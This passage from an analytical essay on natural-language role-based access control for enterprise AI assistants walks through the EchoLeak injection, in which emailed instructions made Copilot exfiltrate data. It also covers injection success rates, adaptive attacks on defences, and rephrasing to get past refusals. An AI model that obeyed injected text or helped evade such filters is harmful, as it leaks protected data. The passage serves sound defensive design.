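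The best-known enterprise case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Aim Security discovered. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the attack. The attacker emailed instructions to an employee, and Copilot followed them, retrieving other data and encoding it in a request that the attacker could observe. The employee did not have to do anything. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft has fixed the flaw and reported no known attacks on customers. The full title of *EchoLeak* (2025) calls it the first real exploit of this kind in a production system.

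EchoLeak changed what the assistant did with material the employee was allowed to read. It did not change the employee's permissions, because Copilot takes those from ordinary software. With a natural-language role, injected text could also change the access decision.

### How well the defences hold

The newest large models resist injection much better than earlier ones. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports results from a benchmark of instructions hidden in content that agents read. Against Claude Opus 5, attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports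 that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in a separate test of 129 browser scenarios.

How often attacks succeed depends heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% for 200. Safeguards reduced the second figure only to 57.1%. The source of the text also matters, especially for an assistant that answers from documents and so reads a lot of text the user didn't write. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives a failure rate for Sol of about 0.05% on attacks in the user's own message, but 3.77% on attacks hidden in other content.

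None of these tests measured decisions about roles. They also used large models that companies access over the internet, whereas ARBITER runs models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on the company's own computers. Opus 5's rates may not apply to these smaller models.

Low success rates on a fixed set of attacks can also mislead. Narisetty and colleagues describe an evaluation of twelve published defences, most of which were originally reported to stop almost all attacks. Attackers who knew how each defence worked and adapted to it succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

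### Asking again

Sara, the sales manager, doesn't need an injection. If the assistant refuses to tell her what a senior engineer earns, she can ask what an engineer costs the company, or what salary to assume in a customer's quote. ARBITER's best model let through about 9% of forbidden queries. If ten attempts were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed is

1 − (1 − 0.09)¹⁰ = 1 − 0.39 = 0.61

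or 61%. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that recognises a question about pay will probably recognise the next version too. At the other extreme, 9% of forbidden questions would always get through and the rest never would, so repetition would gain Sara nothing.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a strong prompt injection attack succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been 38% and 99%. Repetition helped less than that, but an attacker with ten attempts still succeeded about seven times as often as one with a single attempt.

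There is also some evidence that models judge unfamiliar questions less accurately. Half of the requests in the test by Almheiri and colleagues were paraphrases of questions from the training data. On the Dolly questions, the six models that wrote their own answers were five to eight percentage points more accurate on the paraphrases than on new questions.

A metadata filter refuses a forbidden request however the user rephrases it. A company that relies on a model could limit failed attempts, as websites do with passwords, but a lock after five refusals would shut out ordinary staff. ARBITER's best model refused 28% of allowed queries, and at that rate someone who asked 20 legitimate questions a day would get five or six refusals. Logging refusals is more practical. David C recommends logging failed attempts because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works.

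### Who can change the rules

Anyone who can edit the text that the software inserts into the prompt can grant access. That text includes the role's paragraph, the worked examples and the general instructions. If the software copied each person's job description from a profile page that employees edit themselves, Sara could write her own role.

When one prompt contains every role description, an edit to one role can change decisions about another. An administrator with authority only over sales roles could therefore change what Helen, the HR partner, can find out. Saltzer and Schroeder warned against this kind of dependence in their principle of least common mechanism, which is to minimise the mechanisms that all users share.

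A company can store role text like program code, with exact rules about who may edit it and a record of every version. It can also require a second person to approve each edit, which Saltzer and Schroeder called separation of privilege and compared to a safe-deposit box that needs two keys. However, the approver cannot see from the wording alone how an edit will affect the model's decisions. Changing "monitor costs" to "monitor costs, including staff costs" in the finance analyst's paragraph looks like a clarification, but the model may interpret it as permission to disclose salaries. The approver should therefore see the new wording alongside a list of the test requests whose decisions it changes.

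### Same text, different decisions

Replacing the model can change the policy even if nobody edits the role descriptions. Lorenzo and colleagues gave four models the same role descriptions, and the false refusal rates ranged from 28% to 63%. Two models with identical error rates may also disagree. If each wrongly permits 24 of the 261 forbidden queries but they have no mistakes in common, 48 decisions change when the company switches models. A test before the switch should therefore compare individual decisions as well as overall rates.

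A company that runs its own model can keep the same version for as long as it likes. If it uses a hosted service, the provider may update or withdraw the model. Even a fixed version may produce different decisions on the same request.

### Listing who can read the memo

Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether there is "any way that O'Hara could access file X". With classical roles, a program can work this out from the assignments and the rules for changing them. With natural-language roles, an administrator can only ask the model particular questions. Asking one question for every pairing of 4,000 roles with a million documents would take four billion decisions, or about 25 years of computing at a fifth of a second each. Even that would cover only one wording and one version of the model.

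The company can instead log what happened. For each answer, the log must include the user and her role, the question, the passages, both filters' decisions, and the versions of the role text and the model. *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) proposes something similar for financial agents, tying each authorisation to the policy in force at the time and to evidence recorded afterwards. From this log, an auditor can find out why Sara received an answer, but not who else could have got it by asking differently.

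Saltzer and Schroeder were cautious about recording a breach instead of preventing it. They gave the example of a military plan, where recording can work because commanders can replace the plan if they know the enemy has seen it. Our company could similarly revise a leaked price list, but it cannot make Sara forget the reorganisation memo. The log also contains the salaries that appeared in answers, so it needs strict access rules of its own.

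### The case for checking meaning

Defenders of natural-language roles can reply that exact software also enforces wrong labels, such as those on the 500 restricted documents our company had marked as open. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that enforcing a policy does not ensure that it matches what people intended, and that administrators sometimes make policies too permissive.

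A model can also detect sensitive information that has no label. If Helen copies a salary into an open document, an output filter might recognise the figure as pay. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) argues that static systems may grant too little access or too much. It proposes a component that withholds information when its privacy risk outweighs its usefulness for the task. Saltzer and Schroeder described their principles as warnings, so a design that breaks one deserves careful review but is not necessarily insecure.

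These are good reasons to add a model's check, but weaker reasons to remove the exact check on labels. A wrong label exposes one document, and an administrator can find it by listing what each role can read. A phrase that fools the model may work on many documents, and an attacker can keep trying new phrases. The model's check is most useful where the labels don't cover a case, and it can help there without the power to grant access.

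### Requiring both checks

The company can combine the two by requiring both to agree. For a user u, a question q and a document d:

permit(u, q, d) if and only if exact(u, d) = yes and model(u, q, d) = yes

When a request must pass both an exact check and a model's check, the model can only add refusals to those the exact check makes. Ordinary software should run the exact check first, so that forbidden passages never enter the prompt, and should treat any reply from the model other than a clear yes as a refusal.

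Suppose 1% of labels are wrong in each direction, the model has the error rates of ARBITER's best version, and label errors and model errors are independent. The last column gives the false permit rate if an attacker can make the model approve every request.

| Design | False permits | False refusals | False permits under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact check only | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Model only | 9% | 28% | 100% |
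| Either check is enough | 9.9% | 0.3% | 100% |
| Both checks must agree | 0.09% | 28.7% | 1% |

Requiring approval from both the exact check and the model gives the fewest false permits in normal use, and if an attacker controls the model's reply, the company still has the protection of the exact check. Letting either one grant access almost eliminates false refusals but gives more false permits than using the model alone.

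*AgentKernel* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for AI agents, with checks on what an agent intends and exact enforcement by the operating system as the last line of defence. Narisetty and colleagues did a small test of exact rules outside the model on an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B. The rules reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack adapted to the defence did no better. They describe this as a single result on a weak model. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) likewise treats least-privilege access control as necessary but recommends combining it with defences that separate instructions from data.

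The main drawback is false refusals. Out of 1,000 allowed questions, the combined system would refuse about 287, compared with 10 for the exact check alone. *Kairos* (2026) argues that any monitor that can only release or refuse must err towards blocking legitimate work or letting attacks through, because nobody can specify every intention in advance. *Kairos* instead holds an agent's action until a later check approves or rejects it. Our company could similarly hold a doubtful answer for the document's owner to review, but the user would have to wait.

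The company also loses much of what made natural-language roles attractive. Staff create 2,000 new documents each day, and a paragraph can no longer give anyone access to them until they are labelled. Broad labels inherited from folders reduce the work. For example, the exact check could let Felix, the finance analyst, read everything in the finance folder, and his paragraph could exclude anything about the reorganisation. But the guarantee then covers only the folder, so if the model misses a reference to the reorganisation in a budget file, Felix will see it.

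The rule also does not control where an answer goes. In EchoLeak, the employee had permission to read the data, so both checks could have passed. David C mentions the simple remedy of reducing the model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. For a reply to Bob's email, this is close to Bhatt and colleagues' rule that everyone involved must be allowed to read the source.

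An attacker can exploit the model's ability to add refusals. For example, hidden text in the staff handbook might make the assistant refuse everyone's questions about holidays. Saltzer and Schroeder counted denying people the use of information as a security violation, alongside releasing or changing it without authority.

A refusal can also reveal information. Felix may read the salary table, so the exact check passes. If the assistant answers all his questions about the table except the one about leaving dates, he can guess that those dates are significant.
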